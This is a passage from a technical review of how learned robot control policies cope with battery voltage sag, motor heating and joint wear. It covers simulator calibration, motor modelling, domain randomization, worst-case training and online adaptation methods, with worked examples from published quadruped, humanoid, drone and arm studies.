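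Verraest and colleagues credit the policy, which estimated the drone's maximum rotor speed during the flight and changed its path accordingly. This is plausible because the estimate closely followed the measured decline. But the drone also had an unusually large thrust reserve. It reached accelerations of 6 g in these tests, and if most of that came from thrust, it could still produce thrust of nearly three times its weight on the drained battery. The drone in the descent example could produce only twice its weight on a full battery. A single flight, with no comparison against a policy that lacked the estimate, is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

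Wear more often causes gradual failure, typically a grasp that drifts off target. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026), which studies robots controlled by a model that takes camera images and written instructions, distinguishes two faults that move an arm by the same amount. A biased joint controller moves the arm off target, but the encoder still measures the true angle, so the error is visible in the policy's inputs. When an encoder loses its zero position, often because of wear, its readings shift along with the arm and don't reveal the error.

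A two-degree error at the shoulder puts the gripper about 24 millimetres to one side at a reach of 70 centimetres. The gripper may still pick up a mug, though off-centre, but miss a screw. If the joint's zero position slips a little further each week, the first signs will probably be a few more dropped objects, which an operator could easily blame on the objects. The same error can make the robot drop a sponge or a pan of hot oil, so the harm depends on the task.

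An oscillating joint also gets worse gradually at first. A joint with Spot's controller gains, an inertia of 0.5 kg·m² and a viscous friction of 1 overshoots by about 48% after a sudden change of target. If the friction halves, the overshoot rises to 56%, which a policy may tolerate. But the delay from backlash counteracts damping, and once it outweighs the damping that remains, the vibration no longer dies away. A slow change in the gearbox then causes a fairly sudden change in the robot's behaviour, and the shaking may make a walking robot fall.

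### Failures with an established cause

Robots fall often, but researchers seldom establish that a low battery or a worn part was responsible. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a small robot built for reinforcement learning research, shows how to prove an electrical cause. In long experiments, the robot's motors repeatedly lost communication for very short periods. The researchers set an oscilloscope to record whenever an error occurred and found a brief drop in supply voltage each time. They suspected that vibration was loosening the contact in the power connector, and when they replaced the connector with a direct connection, the voltage drops stopped. The evidence is convincing because it combines a measurement at the moment of failure with a repair that removed the problem, but the fault was neither a weak battery nor a worn actuator.

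Among recent failures, the brownouts of the monkey-bar humanoid come closest to a documented battery failure. The results of Ongan and colleagues support voltage sag under load as the cause, but provide no evidence about an old or nearly empty pack. The team also used failures on real hardware to set the parameters of its motor-heating model, which suggests that heat had also stopped the robot, but it does not describe those failures individually.

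The clearest account of wear is still the anecdotal one in the 2023 soccer study. The research literature appears to contain few established cases from 2025 and 2026. Accident reports on commercial drones may contain more, since investigators have reason to recover the logs and examine the parts.

Public falls provide very little evidence about how hidden hardware changes cause failures. Semafor's *China's robot half marathon shows off humanoid advances* (2026) reports that the winning humanoid in a Beijing race in April crashed and needed human help, yet finished in under 51 minutes. Semafor gives no cause for the crash. A long run drains a battery and heats the motors, so either could be responsible, but so could a bad foothold, a software fault or, because the robot was under remote control, an operator's mistake.

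The evidence can also disappear soon after a fall. Battery voltage recovers once the motors stop drawing current, so a pack tested on the bench afterwards may look healthy. The part of the sag that Sánchez Roncero and colleagues measured recovers within seconds. An overheated motor cools, and the impact can loosen a joint or shift an encoder. To tell the causes of the fall from its consequences, an investigator needs a record of voltage, current, temperature and joint error from the last seconds before it, sampled fast enough to catch a dip that lasts a quarter of a second.

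## Preparing the policy before deployment: modelling and randomizing the hardware

Most teams described so far dealt with hardware error before deployment. They made the simulator resemble the robot, randomized what they could not measure, and froze the policy after training. The same approach can cover a weak battery or a worn joint if the simulator includes those conditions.

### The case for solving the problem in training

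A robot that learns while it works has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and its behaviour may change after engineers have tested it. A frozen policy avoids both problems because the network that runs is the one that passed the tests. In *ZEST*, Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies to imitate recorded and animated motion. They exported each network with a record of its settings, checked it in a simulator that mirrors the robot's software, and deployed it to the robot by the same automated process. Using these policies, Boston Dynamics' Atlas, a humanoid of about 100 kilograms, did cartwheels and breakdancing with no training on the robot.

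Simulation also makes rare conditions easy to test. Every combination of five battery voltages, five friction levels and five motor temperatures gives 125 cases. A simulator that runs 4,000 robots in parallel can give each case 32 episodes of 20 seconds at once. On hardware, the same tests would require 22 hours of running and a supply of suitably worn gearboxes, and some would probably break the robot. If a frozen policy never falls in 3,000 independent episodes, its fall rate in that simulator is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, though such a figure is much less informative for a policy that keeps changing.

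A prepared policy also needs no time to detect a fault. A brief voltage sag gives an estimator very little data. A policy trained to jump during voltage sags can, from the start, select a jump that needs less torque.

The success of this preparation depends on whether the simulated hardware conditions include those of the real robot. Engineers can make the hardware model more accurate or train the policy over a range of models.

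### Fitting a simulator to Spot

The Spot experiments of Miller and colleagues are a good test of modelling because the team did not randomize joint friction, controller gains or torque limits. When their first policies ran on the robot, the motors produced less torque than expected, the legs swung forward slowly, and the joints overshot their targets. The team responded by fitting joint friction and the knees' torque-speed limit. A lead screw drives each knee, so the available torque varies with the knee's angle and speed, whereas the hips have a constant limit.

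They reduced the unknowns to eight numbers. Two were friction values, one for the hips and one for the knees. The other six described the knee's torque-speed limit, with three for each direction: the maximum torque, the top speed, and the speed at which the torque starts to fall.

To collect data, they ran an initial policy on the robot through four command sequences, five times each. The sequences were running at 4 metres per second, moving in each of the six directions the operator can command, following randomly changing commands, and following commands from a user. They then ran the same sequences in simulation.

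The team compared the distributions of joint angles, joint speeds and policy outputs in the two sets of recordings, ignoring when each value occurred. They scaled these quantities by the controller gains, which converts them all to newton-metres. A moment-by-moment comparison would have worked badly because two runs that start slightly differently drift apart even if the dynamics are identical. The team could not start the simulator from the robot's exact state, because onboard sensors do not measure quantities such as body height.

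One of their two measures was the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that samples must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two equally large sets of single numbers, sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| x_{(i)} - y_{(i)} \right|$$

If the simulated values are 10, 20 and 30 newton-metres and the real ones are 12, 20 and 36, the distance is 2.7. The other measure, maximum mean discrepancy, maps the samples into a space with many more dimensions and compares their averages there. With a function $k$ that gives the similarity of two samples, its square is

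$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x, x'$ are simulated samples and $y, y'$ real ones. When the distributions match, a simulated sample resembles the real ones as much as it resembles other simulated ones, and the terms cancel. Both measures ignore the order of events, which protects them from drift but could hide an error that affects only timing.

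CMA-ES, an evolutionary search algorithm, then searched for the eight values that made the distributions most alike. Each round tested ten candidate sets in the simulator and generated the next ones closer to those that had done better. After 100 rounds, or 1,000 candidates, the team retrained the policy with the best values and slightly adjusted the reward weights. One pass of this process was enough to raise Spot's top speed from 3.8 to 5.2 metres per second, compared with 1.6 for the manufacturer's default controller. The robot could now also run with all its feet off the ground for part of each stride.

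The fitted values suggest that the torque-speed limit mattered far more than friction. The knee's friction was 0.18 newton-metres, less than 0.2% of its maximum torque of 97. Its available torque starts to fall at about 9.5 radians per second and reaches zero at 25, leaving only about 50 newton-metres at 17. This is an inference, because the team did not retrain with friction alone or the limit alone.

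It is less clear why the robot went no faster than 5.2 metres per second. The power distribution limits that the simulator left out still slowed the leg swing, but the robot was also already close to 5.5 metres per second, the highest speed commanded in training.

*Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) uses the same method and reports that calibrating only the knees' torque-speed limits was sufficient, again in one round. Training also randomized actuator friction, stiffness and damping, so engineers can fit some parameters and still vary others.

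### A power limit shared by all the joints

The Spot model that Sleiman and colleagues started from was good enough for most motions but not for a continuous backflip. For that, they copied Spot's power limiter into the simulator. The limiter adds up the mechanical power that all the actuators request and the heat lost in their windings, roughly

$$P_{\text{total}} = \sum_{j=1}^{12} \left( \tau_j \dot q_j + R_j i_j^2 \right)$$

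and reduces the torque of selected joints to keep the total within set limits. The rule for selecting joints is proprietary.

With such a limiter, the torque available to one joint depends on how much power the others draw. If four joints each request 600 watts at push-off and the total limit is 2,000 watts, the limiter has to cut 400 watts, even though each motor is within its own torque-speed limit. A separate limit for each joint cannot represent this. The missing power distribution limits in the earlier Spot study may well have been the same mechanism.

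Sleiman and colleagues also replaced the ideal motor with a more detailed one:

$$\tau_{\text{out}} = \eta\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{in}}}{1 + k|\tau_{\text{in}}|} - I\alpha\right) - K_c \tanh(s\omega) - K_v\,\omega$$

The fraction represents magnetic saturation, which makes each extra ampere produce less torque at high current. The term $I\alpha$ is the torque needed to accelerate the rotor, and $\eta$ is the gearbox efficiency, which has different values for driving and braking. The last two terms are Coulomb and viscous friction, with a smooth function replacing the sudden change of sign at zero speed. The manufacturer supplied most of the values. The team estimated $\eta$ from recordings of backflips and other fast motions, then sampled it randomly from the estimated range during training.

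The backflip shows that the complete model was adequate, but the team made several changes at once, so it does not show how much the limiter contributed. A more controlled test used the Unitree G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid whose motors drive the waist and ankles through linkages, which change the motor inertia that each joint has to move. Sleiman and colleagues trained one set of policies with the linkages' effect on inertia and another without it. Although both sets did about equally well in simulation, on the robot the policies with the correct inertia worked reliably in a cartwheel, a table-tennis motion and a climb down from a box, while the others consistently failed at all three. The controller gains also depended on the inertia, so the failures could have come from the incorrect gains or from the incorrect inertia in the simulation.

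### The 11.67-second sprint

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) achieved the fastest result from detailed motor modelling, described in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion*. Their 36.5-kilogram quadruped, BlackPanther2, ran 100 metres outdoors in 11.67 seconds with a peak speed of 11.65 metres per second, and reached 13.2 on a treadmill. They believe this is a record for a four-legged robot.

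Their torque-speed limit includes the voltage that the winding inductance uses up, as in the braking condition from the battery section. They also reduce the commanded torque $\tau_c$ to allow for magnetic saturation:

$$\tau_{\text{output}} = \tau_c\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{|\tau_c|}{\tau_m}\right)$$

where $\tau_m$ is the greatest torque and $\alpha$ comes from bench measurements. They then trained policies with simpler motor models and compared top speeds in a different simulator:

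| Motor model during training | Top speed in simulation (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Inductance and saturation included | 12.4 |
| Simple motor equation, no inductance | 11.7 |
| Constant torque limit up to a top speed | 11.0 |

The ranking is plausible but weaker evidence than the sprint itself. The test simulator probably used the refined motor model, which would have given the policy trained with that model an advantage. The result also depended on how the team chose training speeds. When they kept the refined model but chose speeds uniformly at random, instead of close to the robot's current speed, the top speed was also 11.0. They report no hardware runs with the simpler models, although the torques and speeds recorded outdoors agreed closely with the simulated ones near the motors' limits.

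The sprint does not show how the policy would run on a low battery. The motor model includes the supply voltage, but Tao and colleagues set it to 60 volts. A drop to 54 volts would lower each motor's no-load speed by 10%. They cite the Spot study as an example of battery modelling, but none of that study's eight parameters describes the battery.

### How a fitted model ages

A model fitted to a fresh robot becomes less accurate as the hardware changes, at a rate that can be roughly estimated from the Spot values. If the fall in knee torque at high speed comes from back-EMF, a 15% lower voltage would reduce the knee's top speed from 25 to about 21 radians per second, and the torque available at 17 radians per second from 50 to about 27 newton-metres. Tripling the knee's friction would reduce the torque by less than half a newton-metre. In a hard run, the model could therefore be out of date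 before the battery is empty, while ordinary gear wear might hardly matter for years. Wear would matter more on a robot with more friction in its gears.

Repeating the fit at every service is a reasonable way to handle actuator wear. Each repeat requires twenty recorded runs, a thousand simulated candidates and a newly trained policy. Sleiman and colleagues' policies each took about ten hours to train on one graphics processor. Battery voltage falls too quickly for refitting at each service to track, so the simulator has to vary the voltage during training.

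Varying the hardware is easier if the model has physical parameters, such as friction or voltage, that an engineer can change to represent an older robot. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes an alternative without these parameters, called an actuator network, which learns from recorded joint data to predict torque from recent joint positions and speeds. Transfer was difficult until the team added the network. Such a network can reproduce effects that nobody wrote an equation for.

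### Averages and worst cases

Domain randomization means training over many simulated versions of the robot with different physical parameters. Usually the simulator draws a set of hidden parameters $\phi$ at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. Training then looks for the policy with the best average result:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim p(\phi)}\left[ J(\pi, \phi) \right]$$

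Here $J(\pi,\phi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ on a robot with parameters $\phi$, and $p(\phi)$ is the distribution that the engineers chose. Worst-case training replaces the average with a minimum over a set $\Phi$ of possible robots:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\phi \in \Phi}\; J(\pi, \phi)$$

Training for the best average score and training for the best worst-case score can produce different policies. Suppose a fast policy scores 100 on a healthy robot and 20 on a weak one, while a careful policy scores 80 and 70. If one simulated robot in ten is weak, the fast policy has the higher average, 92 to 79, but the careful policy has the higher worst-case score, 70 to 20. The careful policy has the higher average only when more than about 29% of the simulated robots are weak.

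Worst-case training suits safety better, since safety limits apply at every step on every robot. But its outcome depends heavily on the boundary of $\Phi$. If the set includes a nearly dead battery, the policy may move slowly on all batteries. Finding the true minimum is also impractical with many parameters. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) mentions adversarial training as another route to robust policies. This approximates worst-case training by training an opponent that makes the task harder, but it protects the policy only against weaknesses the opponent found. A compromise is to average over the worst tenth of the sampled robots.

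The average can also give too little weight to old robots, which tend to have a weak battery, loose gears and slipping encoders all at once. If a simulator draws three parameters independently and uniformly, all three fall in their worst fifth in only one episode out of 125. Engineers could instead draw the robot's age first and let it shift the other parameters together.

### Early results with an arm and a quadruped

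Peng and colleagues used the average objective to train a seven-joint arm to push a puck to a target. They did little to calibrate the simulator, but varied 95 parameters over wide ranges. The mass of each link ranged from a quarter to four times its default value, joint damping from a fifth to twenty times, and controller gains from half to double.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
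|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized, with the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomized, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization clearly made the difference between some success and none. The advantage of memory on the real arm is less certain, because a gap of that size could arise by chance in so few trials. Peng and colleagues also trained policies with some parameters held fixed. Success on the real arm fell to 29% without random timing and to 25% without sensor noise, but only to 64% with fixed link masses. This order would have been hard to guess in advance. The team did not test damping or gains separately, although these are closer to what wear changes.

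In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explicitly randomized battery voltage and wear when training the Minitaur, a small quadruped with eight motors and no gearboxes. They varied the voltage from 14.0 to 16.8 volts, and motor strength from 80 to 120% because it can change through "wear and tear". The Minitaur's position controller multiplies its output by the battery voltage, so a low battery weakens the response at every speed. Near standstill, and ignoring saturation, a simulated motor at 80% strength and 14.0 volts had about two thirds of the torque of a normal motor on a full battery.

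The policies worked on the robot without further training. It galloped at 1.18 metres per second, compared with 1.34 in simulation, and trotted at 0.60, compared with 0.50.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether randomization could make up for a poor model. They trained 100 controllers in each of several groups and ran the best three from each group on the robot, three times each. Controllers trained in a simulator without a proper motor model or delays performed poorly on the robot, even when training included random pushes, which had much the same effect as varying the parameters. With an accurate motor model, delays and random pushes, performance on the robot was close to that in simulation. Once the model was good, randomization narrowed the gap further. In the best group, the robot trotted more than three metres without falling in all nine runs.

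That group's policies received only four inputs, all describing the body's tilt. Adding the eight motor angles improved results in simulation but worsened them on the robot, probably because the real readings differed from the simulated ones. This supports the earlier warning about voltage inputs that training does not simulate properly.

Neither study deliberately compared a fresh robot with a worn one, or a full battery with a low one. They show that randomization helps with constant errors, which makes it plausible that the same training prepares a policy for later changes of similar size.

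### What recent recipes vary

Recent recipes look much like the early ones. *CTBC* (2025), which trains a two-legged robot on wheels to climb obstacles, uses the same range for motor strength as the Minitaur study:

| Parameter | Peng and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | *CTBC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor strength (× normal) | – | 0.8–1.2 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Controller gains (× normal) | 0.5–2 | – | 0.8–1.2 |
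| Joint damping or friction | 0.2–20 × normal damping | 0–0.05 N·m friction | – |
| Battery voltage | – | 14.0–16.8 V | – |
| Delay | 1–8 ms on average | 0–40 ms | 0–20 ms |

*Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) varies motor strength to account for imperfect torque output. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) varies motor strength together with joint damping, friction and action delay.

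Randomizing motor strength is a poor substitute for randomizing battery voltage on a robot with current control. At a strength of 0.8, the example motor from the battery section can deliver 4.8 newton-metres at every speed up to its limit. A low battery leaves the available torque unchanged at low speed but removes it near top speed, which no single multiplier can reproduce. Training with variable motor strength prepares a policy for weakened magnets, but it may not prepare it for a fast jump on a low battery.

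Half of the motor strength range from 0.8 to 1.2 represents motors that are stronger than normal, which makes sense if engineers are unsure of the normal value. But heat, weak magnets and low voltage all reduce torque, so a narrower range from 0.7 to 1.0 would cover more of a robot's later life. Friction needs to vary both above and below its normal value, because wear can raise or lower it.

For joint wear, *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots from recorded human motion, randomizes joint friction and the zero position of each joint. The team added friction because the ankle linkage of the Atlas R1 humanoid tended to stick. None of these recipes includes backlash. The closest is *SENSE-STEP* (2026), which varies actuator hysteresis in a soft quadruped. With hysteresis, a joint's response depends on which way it was moving before, much as it does with backlash. An engineer could randomize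 the gap size in the backlash formula, but simulating the impact between gear teeth requires very short time steps, which would slow training.

### Why a wide range makes a policy cautious

If a policy cannot tell which robot it is running on, a wider range forces it into a worse compromise. Consider a joint that needs a torque $\tau$ from a motor with an unknown gain $g$. If the penalty is the square of the torque error, the best single command is

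$$u = \tau\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}$$

For gains spread evenly around 1, this gives:

| Range of gains | Best command (% of the torque needed) | Typical torque error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.2 | 99% | 11% |
| 0.5–1.5 | 92% | 28% |
| 0.2–1.8 | 82% | 42% |

The average motor is the same in every row, but the command gets weaker as the range widens, because an unexpectedly strong motor causes the largest errors. If too little torque were worse than too much, the best command would get stronger as the range widened. This may be why Sleiman and colleagues warn that too much randomization can make a policy too conservative or too aggressive.

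In simulation, Tan and colleagues found that controllers trained with randomization had a lower average and peak reward across the test conditions than controllers trained without it, but their reward varied less from one condition to another. Giving up some reward for consistency can make sense when safety is a requirement, but not when the randomized parameters hardly affect the task. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) reports that common randomization choices often added negligible robustness to a walking quadruped.

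The compromise becomes smaller if the policy receives a measurement of the parameter. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trained all their drone-racing policies with the same battery model. With the higher thrust limit, adding battery voltage as an input cut the average time for twenty laps from 99.8 to 95.2 seconds, and tracking error on hardware fell by 15.3%. When they replaced the voltage reading in simulation with a recording from a different battery condition, the drone tracked a difficult circle less accurately, which shows that the policy's commands depended on the reading. Friction and backlash have no such sensor, so the policy has to infer them from motion or keep the compromise.

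### Changes within an episode

Training episodes lasted about 4 seconds for the arm and about 6 for the Minitaur, and the simulator kept most physical parameters fixed during each one. Fixed values are accurate enough for wear and slow discharge, and different starting voltages can represent different stages of a battery's charge.

The robot's own actions cause voltage sag, so if the voltage stays constant within each episode, training never includes a hard push-off that leaves less torque for the next movement. A policy with memory may also learn to estimate the hardware's condition in the first second and rely on that estimate for the rest of the episode. A sudden sag would then make the estimate wrong when demand is greatest.

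The remedy is to simulate the hardware changes themselves during training. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues start each episode at a random voltage between 3.45 and 4.20 volts, then let the simulated battery's voltage sag and its charge drain according to the motors' load. The battery model for the monkey-bar humanoid also included voltage sag within an episode. To model sudden faults, such as a slipping encoder, the simulator can change a parameter at a random moment.

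Heat is harder to include, because it builds up over minutes. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step at 50 Hz, a penalty ten seconds away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, so training barely registers an overheated motor twenty minutes later. Longer episodes would not help much. In the simplest thermal model, a motor under constant load approaches a final temperature

$$T_\infty = T_{\text{air}} + R_{\text{th}} P$$

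where $P$ is the heat produced in the motor and $R_{\text{th}}$ its thermal resistance to the air. With a time constant of 20 minutes, the temperature covers less than 2% of the way to $T_\infty$ in a 20-second episode.

Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* by rewarding a Go2 for lowering the highest predicted final temperature among its motors. The prediction changes with torque and joint speed within a single stride, so the policy can learn from it without a temperature input. Carrying 5 kilograms at 1 metre per second, the robot overheated after 19 minutes with an ordinary learned policy. With the new policy, it walked for 174 minutes until the battery ran down, and its hottest motor was still 14 °C below the shutdown threshold. The policy kept working throughout the discharge, which fits the earlier point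 that slow walking uses little of the torque-speed range.

Ségas and colleagues used a reward to prevent much of the hardware change instead of preparing the policy for it. A similar reward might slow wear, but it would need a model of how much each stride wears the gearbox, and Archard's law gives only a rough estimate.

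## Adapting the policy on the robot

A frozen policy is limited by the simulations it was trained in. Online adaptation uses data that the robot gathers during operation to update the policy or an estimate that the policy uses. Some methods keep the network's weights fixed and update only the estimate. Others change the weights, which allows larger corrections but makes the robot's behaviour harder to test in advance.

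### What a compromise policy gives up

*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review, lists actuator heating and mechanical wear among the gradual changes that call for adaptation after deployment. Training is unlikely to cover the full range of these changes. Five friction levels for each of twelve joints give about 244 million combinations. A network can interpolate between conditions it was trained on, so random sampling does not need to include every combination. But a simulator cannot vary a fault it has no parameter for, such as a cracked bracket or a snagging cable.

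Training on a wider range also makes a healthy robot perform worse, because it has to move as if it might be weak. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) show an extreme case in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, using a 15-kilogram payload on the TRON 1, a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kilograms. They trained one policy with payloads up to 3 kilograms and another with payloads up to 20. In simulation, the robot soon fell backward under the load with the first policy. With the second, it dropped into a deep crouch and walked on its knees, which kept it stable across the policy's whole training range but was useless as a way of walking. With a policy adapted to the actual load, it walked upright and completed 97% of the test segments.

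The crouch may be partly due to the reward and the training schedule, so it does not prove that wide ranges always fail this badly. Refitting the simulator did almost as well under the payload, at 96%. On a slippery floor, however, the fit estimated a friction coefficient of 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the policy trained with that estimate failed every segment, while the adapted policy completed 99% of them.

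### Inferring the robot's condition from recent motion

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation, which many later systems build on. Its training has two stages, both in simulation. In the first, the policy receives a short code $z_t$ that describes the hidden parameters $\phi_t$:

$$z_t = \mu(\phi_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the robot's measured state and $a_t$ is its action. The hidden parameters are 17 numbers: the payload and its position, the strengths of the twelve motors, the ground friction and the terrain height. The encoder $\mu$ compresses them into an eight-number code. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the code keeps the information that helps the policy choose better actions.

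A real robot cannot supply $\phi_t$, so the second stage trains another network, the adaptation module, to estimate the code $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The simulator provides the true code, so this is ordinary supervised learning with the error $\|\hat z_t - z_t\|^2$. During this stage the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, including the bad early ones, so the module learns from stumbles as well as smooth walking.

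On the robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy acts a hundred times a second using the latest estimate. Because neither network's weights change, engineers can test the complete system against simulated faults before deployment, which keeps much of the advantage of a frozen policy.

The eight-number code also avoids some of the trouble with hardware changes that produce identical motion, because the module does not have to name the cause. It only has to produce a code that leads to the right action. In simulated tests whose conditions changed about once a second on average, this made a clear difference:

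| Policy | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Randomized training, no estimate | 62.4% |
| Direct estimate of the physical parameters | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| True parameters supplied | 76.2% |

Rapid Motor Adaptation closed about four fifths of the gap in success rate between a policy trained with plain randomization and one that knew the true physical parameters. A slower method, which used 40,000 samples from the test environment to search for a good encoding of those parameters, succeeded in only 41.7% of episodes because the conditions kept changing.

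The hardware was a Unitree A1, a quadruped weighing about 12 kilograms. It carried payloads of up to its own weight with a high success rate and crossed an oily sheet in 90% of runs. With the module switched off, the robot rarely fell under the heaviest loads but also did not move forward. Kumar and colleagues left the plain randomized policy out of the hardware trials to avoid damaging the robot, so the comparison in the table comes only from simulation.

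The abstract gives wear and tear as a reason for the method, but the trials covered payloads and terrain, not worn joints or low batteries. Training varied motor strength only from 0.90 to 1.10 times normal. A motor at 80% strength is outside that range, and the module may output the code for a different condition from training. The half-second history is also too long for voltage sag. At the end of a quarter-second dip, half of the history still comes from before the dip.

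*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) returns to estimating physical quantities. Its module uses 20 time steps to predict the trunk's mass and each joint's range of motion, default angle and torque limit. In simulation, the estimates settled within 0.4 seconds of a sudden change. A real Go2 kept walking with one leg locked by software, and with a 5-kilogram payload, when policies without adaptation failed.

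An engineer can interpret such an estimate, unlike an eight-number code. But the module was trained on recordings that varied only joint range and trunk mass, so its torque-limit output probably contains little information about a weak motor. No reported test checked that output.

None of these estimates includes a measure of its uncertainty. *Pay Attention to How You Drive* (Wang, Zhu and Johnson, 2023) adds one to the controller of a small off-road vehicle. One network condenses everything the vehicle has experienced into a context vector. A second network uses this vector to predict a spread of possible next states for each action. A planner compares candidate actions by the average cost of their worst predicted outcomes. The vehicle drives slowly when it has little data, because the spread is wide and the worst outcomes are bad. It speeds up as data accumulates and the spread narrows.

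Wang and colleagues report lap times about 41% better than those of a non-adaptive baseline. In simulation, after 50 seconds of driving on each new vehicle, the method averaged 7.2 seconds per lap and 0.004 violations of the track and acceleration limits per run. A model that learned each vehicle from scratch needed 500 seconds of driving to reach 6.9 seconds and 0.009 violations. Starting cautiously suits a vehicle that can slow down while it learns, but it helps much less with a jump, because the robot has to use full power before it has measured how the battery responds.

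### The 10-volt experiment

If the hardware has changed beyond the range covered in training, a better estimate may not be enough, because the policy has never learned how to act under those conditions. *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct early test with a low supply voltage. The team changed the policy's weights on a Minitaur, the small gearless quadruped used in the 2018 randomization study.

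Their training differs from domain randomization in what it rewards. Randomization looks for weights that score well on average as they stand. Meta-learning looks for weights that score well after a short period of adaptation:

$$\theta_{\text{meta}} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim p(\phi)}\left[ J\big(U(\theta, \phi),\, \phi\big) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights, and $U$ is the adaptation procedure, which takes the starting weights, tries them on a robot with parameters $\phi$ and returns adapted weights. Song and colleagues trained the starting weights by altering them at random, letting each altered version adapt in simulation, and moving the weights towards the alterations that scored better after adapting.

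The simulated robots had battery voltages from 14.8 to 16.8 volts and motor strengths from 70 to 100%. Body and leg masses ranged from 75 to 150% of normal. Training also varied motor damping, foot friction and control delay.

For $U$, Song and colleagues used a method they call batch hill-climbing. Starting from the current weights $\theta^{(q)}$, it makes $P$ copies, each with a different random change $\alpha g_i$, and runs every copy on the robot for one episode. The version with the highest measured reward $\tilde J$ becomes the new starting point:

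$$\theta^{(q+1)} = \arg\max_{\theta \,\in\, \{\theta^{(q)},\; \theta^{(q)}+\alpha g_1,\; \dots,\; \theta^{(q)}+\alpha g_P\}} \tilde J(\theta)$$

The current weights stay unchanged if no copy performs better. On the real robot, five rounds of ten copies took 50 episodes of 3 seconds each, or 150 seconds of walking.

This simple update is useful on real hardware, where the same policy can score very differently from one run to the next. Averaging several runs of each copy would reduce the noise, but the same 50 episodes would then test far fewer copies. A method that estimates a gradient combines all the scores, so one unlucky fall can distort the whole update, whereas in hill-climbing it only eliminates one copy. Song and colleagues proved a bound on hill-climbing's average shortfall that holds even if some scores are far too low, but not if some are far too high, because a lucky run can still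 win a round.

For the test, they reduced the supply from 16.8 to 10 volts and fixed a 500-gram mass, about 8% of the robot's weight, to its right side. The voltage was about a third below the lowest used in training, and they had never shifted the centre of mass sideways in training. Before adaptation, the robot leaned and turned to the right. After the 50 episodes, its return, the total reward per episode, had doubled. The body's roll angle was back near zero, and the robot walked further and straighter.

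A policy trained with ordinary domain randomization scored about as well as the starting weights and clearly worse than the adapted ones. Song and colleagues also tried gradient-based meta-learning with the same 50 episodes, split into two gradient steps of 25. That policy started at a similar level and did not improve. In a second task, with tennis balls in place of the rubber feet, hill-climbing again increased the walking distance, while the gradient method made the policy worse. Song and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradient estimates, and list overheating motors and a falling battery level among the sources of noise in their experiments.

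This is good evidence that a few minutes of data can improve a policy on badly altered hardware. It is weaker evidence about battery loss, because the voltage and the load changed together. The side mass caused the lean, and correcting the lean accounts for an unknown part of the gain. The hardware tests also did not include adaptation on the unmodified robot, so some of the improvement may have come from correcting ordinary simulator error. *SHOES* (2026) makes this more plausible. It fitted a Go2 with shoes and fine-tuned the policy on the robot. In a test of backward walking, the robot with shoes and the adapted policy tracked its commands better than the barefoot robot with the original policy.

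At low motor speeds, the test at 10 volts may also have been close to the training conditions. Near standstill, the Minitaur's torque is proportional to supply voltage, so 10 volts gives about 60% of the torque of a full battery. If the simulator treated motor strength as a multiplier on torque, a training robot at 70% strength and 14.8 volts had about 62% of full-battery torque. The test went well beyond training only at higher speeds, because the motors' top speed fell to about 60% of its full-battery value, compared with 88% in the worst training case.

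The reward was the robot's forward speed, measured by motion-capture cameras in the laboratory, minus a penalty for energy use. A robot in a warehouse would need another way to score each run. It could estimate its speed from onboard sensors, but a slipping foot or a shifted encoder may corrupt the estimate just when the robot needs to adapt.

In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) adapt the policy without a measured reward. They reuse the critic learned in training and adjust the policy towards actions to which it assigns higher values. On a real Go2 with weights attached to its calves, the adapted policy performed better than the unadapted one, with all the computing on board. But the critic was trained on a healthy robot, and they found that following it can become unstable when the change is severe. They therefore also favour actions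 for which the critic's predictions are less concentrated on one value. They name actuator wear as a motive but tested only added mass and terrain. They also trained their policies without randomization, which left more room for adaptation to help.

### Learning after transfer

The critic can also keep learning on the robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more than a hundred training runs on three machines: an arm that lifts a cube using camera images, a Go1 quadruped, and a small race car that has to park. All three started with policies trained in simulation, then continued learning from measured rewards.

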